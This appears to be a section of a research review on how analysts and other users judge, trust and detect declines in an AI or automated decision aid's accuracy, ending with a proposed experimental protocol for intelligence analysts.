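When an analyst is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and her errors are unrelated to the aid's, a fall in the aid's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent raises their rate of disagreement only from 34 to 46 per cent, as calculated earlier. Each disagreement multiplies the odds that the aid has got worse by 46/34, or 1.35, and each agreement multiplies them by 54/66, or 0.82. If the aid has got worse, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.0307 per question, so she needs about 98 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1, which would take most of a year at two questions a week. If she learned the answers, she would need about 10 questions.

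| Her own accuracy | Disagreement with 90% aid | Disagreement with 60% aid | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 41% | 14 |
| 80% | 26% | 44% | 40 |
| 70% | 34% | 46% | 98 |
| 60% | 42% | 48% | 410 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

An analyst who is guessing disagrees with any aid half the time, however accurate it is, so she can't judge its accuracy by counting disagreements. This makes the aid hardest to judge on the questions where she most needs help.

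The figure of 98 is also optimistic because it depends on her knowing her own accuracy and on that accuracy staying the same. If she moves to a less familiar region and her accuracy falls from 70 to 60 per cent, her disagreement with an aid that is 90 per cent accurate rises from 34 to 42 per cent. That is two-thirds of the rise that a serious decline in the aid would cause. She cannot tell from the disagreement rate alone whether she or the aid has become less accurate.

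Overconfidence also distorts the inference. An analyst who agrees with her aid on 66 per cent of questions, and correctly believes that she is right on 70 per cent, can infer that the aid is right on 90 per cent. If she believes she is right on 90 per cent, she would infer by the same calculation that the aid is right on only 70 per cent.

She can do better by giving more weight to the questions she feels sure about. Suppose her 70 per cent accuracy comes from being right on 90 per cent of easy questions and guessing at an equal number of hard ones. On the easy questions, the aid's decline raises her rate of disagreement with it from 18 to 42 per cent. She would need about 19 easy questions, or 39 in all, to reach 20 to 1. This works only if the aid has declined on the easy questions. If all its new errors are on the hard questions, where she is guessing, her rate of disagreement will not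 change.

### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Cameron Jones and colleagues tested what people learn about an AI adviser when whether it agrees with them doesn't help them judge its accuracy. In the first three experiments, undergraduates at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the water in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. The students got about half the questions right.

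Each student then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser in a text chat. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. The researchers warned students that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not say how accurate it was or that they had told it what to argue.

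The main measure was whether the student adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, which is equivalent to a switch fraction with one disagreement trial per person. In the first two experiments, the student had felt very unsure about that question. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made the fifth question harder for the adviser, who now had to talk each student out of the correct answer she was most confident in. About half the students had conversations with the adviser, and the others saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer.

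| Share who adopted the adviser's fifth answer | Adviser right on first four | Right on two | Wrong on first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of own answer, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of own answer, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of own answer, with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure of own answer, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Hint only, with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Hint only, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

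With feedback, students relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. They had good reason to, since four errors in a row are 625 times as likely from an adviser that is right half the time as from one that is right 90 per cent of the time. Even so, 61 per cent of those who were unsure of their own answer followed an adviser they had just seen give four wrong answers. Some of them may have been changing a guess, as Jones and colleagues estimated from the students' confidence that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

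Without feedback, the adviser's record made no clear difference to reliance. The second experiment alone would be weak evidence for this, because reliance was close to 90 per cent in every group and a good record could hardly have raised it. A bad record could have lowered it, but did not. In the third experiment, reliance had room to rise, and the good adviser again had no advantage. With roughly 50 students in each conversation group, that result is still compatible with a true advantage of up to about 10 percentage points, far smaller than the 46-point gap among students who had feedback.

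The students seem to have started with high trust and lost it only when they saw that the adviser was wrong. A further experiment, in which American adults recruited online all received feedback, suggests the same. In first conversations, before anyone had seen the AI adviser's record, participants sided with it in 83 per cent of disagreements. In last conversations, those for whom it had always been right until then sided with it in 90 per cent, a rise that could easily be due to chance. If reliance starts high, outcome feedback matters mainly because it gives people a reason to rely less on the adviser.

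Feedback can also make people more likely to be misled by an aid that has just begun to fail. In the third experiment, an adviser that had given four correct answers then persuaded 67 per cent of the students who knew its record to abandon a correct belief, compared with 38 per cent of those who did not. The students who knew the record had reasonable grounds to trust the adviser, even though its advice was now wrong.

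Each student had an adviser of only one quality, apart from that last answer, so the experiments compare people who had different advisers. They do not show how one person reacts over weeks when a familiar aid declines. The researchers also did not pay students for accuracy. An adviser built to defend false answers may be more persuasive than one that makes ordinary mistakes.

### Resisting an error without learning from it

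The design of these experiments prevented students from using disagreement to judge the adviser. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, all with high confidence. The adviser agreed with two of the student's answers and disagreed with two, regardless of its quality. On these questions the students were in the position of the analyst who is right half the time. Their confidence could not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so they could judge the adviser only by what it wrote.

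The conversations did contain clues about whether the adviser was right. Across the experiments, an AI adviser that had to defend a false answer used mathematics less often and was more likely to acknowledge the other person's view before disputing it. In 8 per cent of such conversations, it abandoned its position. It did so more than half the time on one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, probably because the false answer was hard to defend without contradiction. On questions where the adviser and the participant had disagreed, the adviser persuaded 71 per cent of people when it held firm but only 8 per cent when it gave way.

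Students also recognised some false claims. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, they followed the adviser in 81 per cent of early disagreements when it was right and 48 per cent when it was wrong. When they saw only hints with no argument, they followed wrong answers about as often as right ones, so they seem to have needed an argument to examine before they could tell that an answer was wrong.

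This ability depended on how sure people were of their own answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the trials on which the adviser's record could not explain the difference. They estimated that a true claim had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the person being advised was 90 per cent confident in her answer, but only about 1 point when she was 50 per cent confident. An analyst might therefore catch a false claim about a missile she has studied for years but miss one about a new leader's plans. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy here, as 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

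Students who rejected an adviser's false claims early on did not rely on it less on the fifth question. They may have felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Nobody had confirmed that they were right, and a person can reject an argument without judging its source.

At the end of the second experiment, the students used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how often the adviser had been wrong.

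| Average rating of how often the adviser was wrong | Adviser right on first four | Right on two | Wrong on first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (first experiment) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Without feedback (second experiment) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, students' ratings distinguished an adviser that was always right from the other two, but not one that was right half the time from one that was always wrong. Their behaviour did not distinguish between the three. Jones and colleagues suggest that students may have sensed the adviser's unreliability too weakly to change what they did. Alternatively, students may have based their ratings on their own behaviour. Having turned down more of the bad adviser's arguments, they would remember more occasions when they thought it was wrong.

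The rating and the decision also concern different things, since a student could think the adviser had been wrong fairly often and still prefer its answer to her own near-guess on the fifth question. That would explain the second experiment but not the third, because students in the third were sure of their final answers. However, their ratings of the adviser's errors reflected its record only if they had received feedback. The evidence that ratings differed without feedback is therefore weaker than the evidence that behaviour did not differ.

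### When people do learn without the answers

Earlier research found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without outcome feedback. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) asked 46 people to judge which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71 per cent of the time. After each first answer, one of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, said which box it favoured and whether it was sure. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. Participants did not know these figures, and only half of them heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

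Even without the tone, participants moved their confidence further towards the advice of the more accurate advisers. They also moved it further for advisers whose expressed confidence was informative, meaning that they were always right when they said they were sure. Participants' ratings of the advisers' competence showed the same pattern, but the differences fell just short of statistical significance in the group without feedback. Behaviour was, if anything, a more sensitive measure than ratings here, whereas the reverse was true when students rated AI advisers.

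Participants had much more information to work with than the students did. They met each adviser about 100 times, could compare four advisers side by side, and answered well above chance on their own. All participants also saw an overall score after each block of trials, which gave them a rough idea of their own accuracy.

Even then, agreement was weak evidence of an adviser's accuracy. On the same task, an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time is expected to agree with such a person on 62.6 per cent of trials, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time on 54.2 per cent (Jaquiery, *Psychology of advisor choice*). Someone who only counted agreements would need about 200 trials with the weaker adviser to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it was the weaker one.

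Part of the effect may also have required no learning, because a better adviser is right more often when it disagrees with someone, and people tend to doubt their wrong answers more than their right ones.

Jaquiery's own experiment shows how hard it is to rule this out. The analysis covered 50 people who did the dots task without learning the answers on trials with advice. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points after advice from the 80 per cent adviser and fell by about 1 point after advice from the 60 per cent adviser. Someone who adopted 24 per cent of correct opposing advice and 18 per cent of incorrect opposing advice from either adviser would produce the same changes, so the changes don't establish that participants distinguished between the advisers.

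Another experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung gives better evidence of learning. In it, 48 people received advice from three advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time and equally likely overall to agree with the participant. One adviser agreed more often when the participant was correct and confident, another when the participant was correct but unsure, and the third showed no such pattern. All three behaved alike on trials where participants felt moderately confident, so any difference in the advisers' influence on those trials must come from what participants had learned on other trials.

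Without feedback, the adviser that agreed with people when they felt confident had the most influence. It clearly influenced them more than the adviser whose agreement followed no pattern, but it was uncertain whether it influenced them more than the one that agreed when they felt unsure. With feedback, the adviser that agreed when people felt confident had the least influence, perhaps because they had seen that its advice added little to what they already knew.

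People appear to use the same shortcut with software. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 online workers to predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They were never told the model's accuracy or the outcomes. The first 20 cases were ones on which people tend to feel confident. For three groups, the model matched the usual human answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of these cases, but it was right on 70 per cent in every group.

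All the workers then saw the same predictions for the same ten harder cases. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed with them least, by about half a standard deviation, whether its predictions were right or wrong. The workers must therefore have carried over an opinion of the model from the first 20 cases.

### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

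People who judge an aid by how often it agrees with them learn how far it shares their views. Agreement is a reasonable guide to the aid's accuracy if its errors are unrelated to theirs, but it is misleading if they and the aid make the same mistakes.

Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy in an experiment with another 46 people. One adviser was right on 80 per cent of trials but agreed with the participant on only 60 per cent. A second was right on 60 per cent but agreed on 80 per cent, because it tended to repeat the participant's mistakes. A third was high on both measures, and a fourth was low on both. Without feedback, participants rated advisers by agreement and showed no sign of taking accuracy into account. Both accuracy and agreement influenced their final answers, but agreement had the larger effect. With feedback, accuracy affected the ratings much more, although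 participants still favoured advisers that agreed with them.

Analysts and their aids are likely to share mistakes, since they often work from the same reporting. Suppose an analyst gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, her aid gets 10 wrong, and they disagree on 34. A hostile state then plants false reports that mislead both. The aid now gets 40 questions wrong, including all 30 that the analyst gets wrong, so they disagree on only the other 10. The aid's accuracy has fallen from 90 to 60 per cent, but an analyst who judges it by agreement will trust it more.

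The form of the advice also affects what people can learn. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Jones and colleagues describe a part of that research in which people estimated the years of historical events and learned how good their advisers were without being told the answers. Each adviser gave a year and a range. A very wide range suggested that the adviser did not know the answer, and a wildly wrong year made this clear. A close estimate could also help people remember the correct year.

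Numerical estimates reveal more than yes-or-no answers because they show how far apart the analyst and the aid are. Suppose both estimate dates with independent, normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 20 years for the analyst and 10 for the aid. The gap between their estimates then has a standard deviation of about 22 years. If the aid's standard deviation rises to 40 years, the gap's standard deviation doubles to about 45. An analyst who knew these figures would need only about four questions to have 20-to-1 evidence that the aid had become less accurate, without ever seeing a correct date.

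The findings conflict less than they seem to. People should be able to learn about an aid without feedback if they know the subject fairly well, use the aid many times and make different mistakes from it. Numerical advice makes this easier still. The results with AI advisers should hold where people have used the adviser only a few times, cannot tell their own good answers from their bad ones, and receive fluent arguments for one of two options. An analyst asking about a missile's range is closer to the first situation, while one asking about an adversary's intentions is probably closer to the second, although a real aid's agreement with her would vary, giving her at least a weak clue that the students lacked.

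### What kind of feedback helps

Outcome feedback does not guarantee that people's trust will follow an aid's accuracy. In Holland and Neyedli's colour task, described earlier, online workers saw every right answer and earned more for being accurate, yet neither their trust in the aid nor their confidence in their own ability changed with the aid's reliability.

The workers' accuracy followed the aid's, more closely in the group whose aid was getting worse. Holland and Neyedli take this as a sign that people who started with a perfect aid became complacent and kept relying on it. That is plausible, but, as in the chess experiment, people's accuracy can follow the aid's even if their reliance stays the same. Participants agreed or disagreed with each recommendation after seeing it, so the data do not show how often they changed their minds.

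The effect of feedback may depend on whose performance it describes. Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, had two groups of ten people identify targets with an automated aid, and gave one group feedback on the aid's performance and the other feedback on their own. The size and duration of changes in the aid's reliability varied across four scenarios. Feedback on the aid helped people adjust their estimates of its reliability promptly, especially when the changes were large and long-lasting. It did not affect their trust ratings or task performance, though with such small groups the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

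An analyst learns about the aid's reliability more directly from feedback on the aid than from feedback on her own answers. After a yes-or-no question, an analyst who learns that her answer was wrong can work out whether the aid was right only if she remembers what it recommended. If she receives a score for a whole session, she cannot separate the aid's contribution from her own.

People who aren't told which of an aid's predictions were right can still use a single figure for its overall accuracy. In a second experiment with 466 online workers, Lu and Yin kept the same task but told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them, without saying which ones. Reliance on the model in later cases depended on that figure, and how often the model had agreed with people no longer had a clear effect.

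An intelligence agency could produce such a figure from the minority of questions that events settle. Suppose it can promptly establish the answer to one question in ten. For the analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time, combining those answers with her disagreements with the aid on the other nine would cut the number of questions needed to detect the fall from 90 to 60 per cent from about 98 to 51. The settled questions have to be representative, but the first to be settled will tend to be puzzles, such as where a unit is based. An aid can keep a good record on those while its judgments of intentions get worse.

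## Experiments with intelligence and military personnel

Few researchers have tested decision aids on intelligence or military personnel. Most of them varied what they told participants about the aid, or some feature other than its accuracy. The main study that did vary accuracy is nearly 20 years old.

### Radar analysts who knew the aid's reliability

*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment with 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force. The analysts worked with synthetic aperture radar images, which are detailed and can be made from long range but look quite unlike photographs. Each test image contained 10 to 18 objects. Some were military targets, which the researchers had arranged according to common combat doctrine, and the rest were distractors. The analysts clicked on every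 object they took for a target.

In half the blocks, a simulated aid drew red rectangles around some of the objects. The aid's reliability, defined as the share of rectangles that contained a real target (the positive predictive value), was 80, 50 or 33 per cent, and the researchers told the analysts the figure for each block. Every analyst viewed 12 images at each level and, for each level, also did a matching block without the aid, using mirror images. The paper does not mention any feedback on the analysts' answers.

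| Rectangles that were correct | Targets marked, with aid | Targets marked, without aid | Distractors marked, with aid | Distractors marked, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71.0% | 57.6% | 27.3% | 17.7% |
| 50% | 68.6% | 69.1% | 23.3% | 23.6% |
| 33% | 52.4% | 65.9% | 20.8% | 25.8% |

Compared with the unaided blocks, the hit rate rose by 13 percentage points with the best aid, hardly changed with the middle one and fell by 14 points with the worst. False alarms moved the same way, by +10, 0 and −5 points. When hits and false alarms rise and fall together, the likely cause is a change in criterion. The criterion, calculated from these averages, fell by 0.34 with the 80 per cent aid, meaning that analysts marked objects more readily, and rose by 0.26 with the 33 per cent aid.

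The analysts' sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from distractors, did not clearly change, and Setter and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on it. Their results table gives differences in hits and false alarms as aided minus unaided, but differences in sensitivity as unaided minus aided. The −0.21 and −0.25 printed for the 80 and 33 per cent aids therefore look like losses, although the columns beside them show gains. Those columns may be mislabelled, since the average hit and false-alarm rates imply that sensitivity fell by about 0.19 with the worst aid. Either way, 12 analysts are too few to rule out a modest change.

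Performance in the unaided blocks also varied more than is ideal. Analysts found 58 per cent of targets in the unaided block paired with the best aid and 69 per cent in the one paired with the middle aid. Their hit rates with those two aids differed by only 2 points, so most of the apparent difference between an 80 and a 50 per cent aid comes from the unaided blocks. The difference between the best and worst aids is better supported, because hit rates fell by 19 points in the aided blocks alone.

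With the least accurate aid, analysts found fewer targets than they did unaided, which is odd because an analyst who ignored the rectangles would have found just as many. Some analysts may have treated a rectangle as a reason to reject an object. That could have been sensible if half the objects were targets, because an object inside a rectangle that was right a third of the time was then less likely to be a target than one outside. If only a third were targets, the rectangles carried no information. The paper does not give the proportion. It also does not separate objects inside the rectangles from those outside, which would show whether analysts relied on the aid or just became more willing to mark every object.

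The analysts knew how reliable the aid was in each block, so the experiment tested how they used a stated figure, not whether they could detect a drop in reliability. Intelligence analysts do something similar when they read reports from human sources, because many agencies grade each source's reliability from A to F. But an analyst who gives a grade its proper weight may still fail to notice that a source has become less reliable.

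Setter and colleagues recommended that developers give analysts valid figures for an aid's reliability. They also expected an aid that displayed its confidence for each object to increase hits without a matching increase in false alarms, but they did not test this.

### Aids that were only described as good or bad

Several larger experiments varied the aid's description but not its accuracy. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser in some trials as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and in others as still being tested. Whether each recommendation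 was right was random, so both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. Participants learned the correct answers only in five practice rounds.

Overall, people changed their answer after 23 per cent of recommendations. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised this by less than 2 percentage points.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers on 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. For the comparison group, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables as in these figures, so the direction of the result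 is more certain than its size.

The cadets evidently paid attention to the description, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Their response was reasonable given what they had heard, but it could not have helped them because the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one.

The paper also reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice on 3.9 per cent of the easier trials and the comparison group did so on 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to be out of all easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. On only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, close to those from the paper's statistical model.

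The finding about correct advice is harder to accept. Cadets "rejected" it on 44.4 per cent of the trials and the comparison group on 45.1 per cent, from which Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms. But the study counted participants as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone whose first answer was already right apparently counted as rejecting advice she agreed with. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the comparison group 52 per cent. If both groups' first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, the cadets had roughly 59 chances to switch to correct advice and took 29 of them, while the comparison group had about 380 and took 78. These rough estimates suggest that the cadets made much better use of correct advice, a difference that the published percentages don't show.

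Military education may not explain the difference. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the comparison group.

*Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 student military pilots in France with 37 experienced pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. In a simulated ground-attack mission, participants had five seconds to choose between two satellite images of a possible target, one from a soldier on the ground and the other from an AI drone. Each source was labelled 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent reliable. The researchers had chosen pairs in which people were equally likely to pick either image, and the labels were unrelated to which image was right.

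| Share who chose the soldier's image | Student pilots | Experienced aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier labelled more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Labels equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI labelled more reliable | 37% | 28% |

Both the students and the experienced aircrew mostly chose the source labelled more reliable, and the aircrew did so more consistently. Participants had no other information, so the best policy was to choose that source every time. When the labels were equal, the aircrew clearly preferred the soldier, even when both sources were labelled only 20 per cent reliable. The students' preference for the soldier was weaker and could have been due to chance.

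### Drone operators and other military users

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, varied the accuracy of a target identification system. Twenty-two US Army drone operators flew an hour-long mission in the Army's simulator. While they searched for an important person in a crowded area, the system alerted them to enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to look at each location and report whether a vehicle was there. Ninety per cent of the alerts were correct for 11 operators, and 70 per cent were correct for the other 11. The researchers do not mention telling the operators these figures, but the operators could judge the system's accuracy by checking the locations.

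Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Operators with the better system did agree more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain, but Wilson and colleagues judged that their manipulation of trust had not worked. The pandemic prevented the team from recruiting the 34 people they had planned, and an experiment with groups this small will miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in five. The result is therefore weak evidence that operators were insensitive to accuracy. The team also recorded how often operators used the system, which would have been better evidence about reliance, but the results they report concern trust.

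The largest experiments with military personnel appear in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers varied whether a recommendation to strike came from the AI or from human intelligence officers, and how much information came with it, but they did not set out to compare accuracy levels.

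In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from people than from an AI, especially when many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the gap. The finding counts against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever an AI suggests, although Shereshevsky cautions that it comes from a single study. It doesn't show whether participants trusted the AI too little, because that depends on how often each source was right, and because a decision to strike also depends on how many civilian deaths someone will accept.

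Two projects modelled their tasks on intelligence analysis but did not vary accuracy either. In *The Role of Trust and Automation*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) assigned 458 participants to one of three ways of annotating text, then had them do three simulated intelligence tasks. The abstract does not give the participants' occupations. Trust in the aid played a significant part in their performance, but the experiment cannot show whether trust would have changed with the aid's accuracy.

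*The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes experiments in which people counted features in images and documents with an AI's help. The tasks resembled work that intelligence analysts do. Hood varied how much the AI explained and whether participants could choose the level of explanation. Experienced professionals were more accurate when they had that choice, whichever level they picked. Participants who received fuller explanations said they had relied on the AI more, but they had not. An agency that surveyed its analysts about their reliance could be similarly misled.

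### What carries over to working analysts

Findings about stated reliability are the most likely to apply to intelligence analysts. The radar analysts, the cadets and the French aircrew all responded to what they were told about an aid, and the better-trained group responded more in both comparisons. Training wasn't the only difference between the groups, since the French aircrew were also about 14 years older than the students. Still, neither comparison suggests that experiments on students exaggerate how much professionals use a reliability figure.

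Findings about learning from experience are less likely to apply to analysts, who get little experience with their aids. The students in the ship experiments made up to 160 decisions in a session and saw the right answer after each one, yet their estimates of the aid's accuracy still lagged behind its actual accuracy. An analyst who asks her aid two questions a week would need a year and a half to ask 160, and the developer may have updated it several times by then. If students adjust slowly even with such frequent feedback, analysts are unlikely to adjust faster from experience alone.

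Analysts have more time than those students had. An analyst with a day to write an assessment can read the reports behind a recommendation and ask a colleague who knows the country, and reviewers will then question the draft. Experiments that allow a few seconds per decision may therefore exaggerate how much bad advice would reach a finished report. This is more reassuring for questions about equipment than about intentions, where checking may only lead the analyst back to the same reports that caused the aid's error. Slow work also gives the aid more ways to influence her. She may reject its conclusion but keep the evidence it selected, and measuring only whether she switches answers would miss this influence.

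The effect of high stakes is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when a decision is risky, but nobody in these experiments could cause a real death or crisis. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre tried to approximate real conditions by observing people in realistic simulations, whereas earlier work had used surveys. They concluded that users may sometimes give an AI's information no weight. Hood warns that laboratory and field studies occasionally produce very different results.

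An agency should therefore not apply a figure from student experiments, such as "people follow wrong advice 20 per cent of the time", to its own staff. It can use student experiments to check a procedure, for example whether the questions are too easy or the drop in the aid's accuracy is too small. It could also run one experiment with students and analysts side by side. If the two groups responded similarly to the change in accuracy, later studies could run preliminary tests on students to save analysts' time.

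This caution doesn't apply to the calculations of when to follow an aid, because they hold for anyone in the same situation, whether a student or a head of department.

### Deception and debriefing

An unannounced drop in an aid's accuracy works as a test only if participants don't expect it, so the experimenter has to withhold information from them. Doing so is easier to justify than stating a falsehood. An experimenter who says that an aid is 90 per cent reliable and then makes it worse has misled participants about a figure they had good reason to believe. She can avoid this by saying only that the aid is often right and sometimes wrong, which remains true after the drop. Hood did more than withhold information, telling participants that the AI used the "latest algorithms" when its output was artificial.

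Wilson and colleagues ran their drone experiment under an exemption in US research rules for brief, harmless and painless studies of behaviour. The exemption covers deception only if participants agree beforehand that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purpose of the research. A consent form can meet this condition without revealing the drop in accuracy by saying that the researchers will explain some features of the study at the end.

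Intelligence officers and soldiers may find it hard to refuse a request that comes through their superiors. At West Point, the director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets asking for volunteers and offered a small bonus towards their marks. Of these cadets, 45 per cent completed the survey. Managers in an intelligence agency should not learn who declined or how any individual performed, and an analyst's record should not show that she followed bad advice planted by the experimenter.

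At the debriefing, the experimenter should explain that the aid became less accurate by design and say when. She should go through the questions it got wrong, because people can remember a persuasive false claim long after they forget where it came from. Participants should have the chance to withdraw their data. She should also tell them that the aid was built for the experiment, or they may start to distrust the one they use at work without good reason. Finally, she should ask them not to discuss the study until everyone has taken part, because in a small office one remark would be enough to alert later participants to the drop in accuracy.

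### A worked protocol

The following experiment would test whether analysts' reliance on an aid falls when the aid becomes less accurate and recovers when its accuracy improves. It would need 120 analysts for about eight hours each.

1. Write 120 yes-or-no questions, each with a page of reporting. Take them from old cases whose answers are now known, and change the names. Try them out on other analysts, and choose a set on which people are right about 80 per cent of the time without help.
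2. Randomly assign the analysts to four groups of 30. For two groups, the aid is right on 36 of the first 40 questions, 20 of the next 40 and 36 of the last 40. For the other two, it is right on 36 in every block.
3. Show one group of each kind the correct answer after every question. Show the other two groups no answers until the debriefing.
4. Tell everyone that the aid is often right but makes mistakes.
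5. For each question, record the analyst's own answer and her confidence in it. Then show the aid's recommendation with a short argument, and record her final answer.
6. Spread the work over two days, with 60 questions on each. The overnight break then falls in the middle of the second block, so neither change in accuracy coincides with a fresh start.
7. After the last question, ask all four groups whether anything about the session changed, then whether the aid changed, then whether its accuracy did, and when.
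8. Debrief everyone.

An analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time, and cannot tell which of her answers are weak, should follow an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time whenever they disagree, but should never follow one that is right only 50 per cent of the time. The best policy therefore reverses when the aid's accuracy drops in the second block. An observer who knew all the accuracy levels would need about six questions to detect the drop if she saw the correct answers, and about 23 if she could only count disagreements. Forty questions leave a margin for real analysts, who know less.

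In the second block, the aid should give all four groups the same advice on 24 questions, correct on 20 and wrong on four. On the other 16 questions, the advice is correct for the groups whose aid stays the same and wrong for those whose aid gets worse. The experimenter should rotate the questions between the two sets. The main measure is how often analysts switch to the aid's answer on the 24 shared questions when it differs from their own.

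The table gives the possible results for the second block, comparing the groups whose aid got worse with those whose aid did not.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Analysts rely on the worse aid less on the shared questions, with or without the answers | They can adjust to a decline from the advice alone |
| They rely on it less only if they see the answers | They are willing to adjust but lack information, so the agency should find ways to score its aids |
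| They rely on it less only if they do not see the answers | There is no obvious reason for this, so the researchers should repeat the experiment before believing it |
| They reject more advice on the 16 altered questions but not on the shared ones | They catch some individual errors but have not changed their view of the aid |
| Reliance falls equally whether or not the aid got worse | Tiredness or practice is the likely cause |
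| They rely on the worse aid more | They may be taking the extra disagreements as a sign of their own mistakes |
| Reliance does not change in any group | They missed the drop, or noticed it and carried on |

The questions at the end help separate the two explanations in the last row. If analysts who saw the answers report a drop far more often than those whose aid stayed the same, but rely on the aid as much as before, they noticed the drop without adjusting, and the researchers should ask them why. If they neither report a drop nor change their behaviour, they have ignored strong evidence and lost accuracy as a result. An analyst who switches to the aid's answer in 70 per cent of disagreements, without telling good advice from bad, would get 59 per cent of the second block right, when she could have got 80 per cent by ignoring the aid. The same result among analysts who saw no answers would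 be less damning, because they had much weaker evidence.

Analysts might also rely less on the aid without reporting a drop in its accuracy any more often than the comparison group. They may have become warier without knowing why, or they may have noticed the drop but forgotten it while answering the last 40 questions.

The third block shows what happens after the aid's accuracy recovers. If analysts' reliance returns to the level of the group whose aid never changed, it tracks accuracy in both directions. If it stays lower, the period of low accuracy has done lasting harm, and an analyst who now never follows the aid will get 80 per cent of her answers right when she could get 90. If reliance never fell, the third block cannot test whether it recovers.

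Each analyst will disagree with the aid on only about seven of the 24 shared questions. With 30 analysts in each group, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The experiment would usually detect a difference of 20 points but often miss one of 10. If the observed difference is 10 points, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points.
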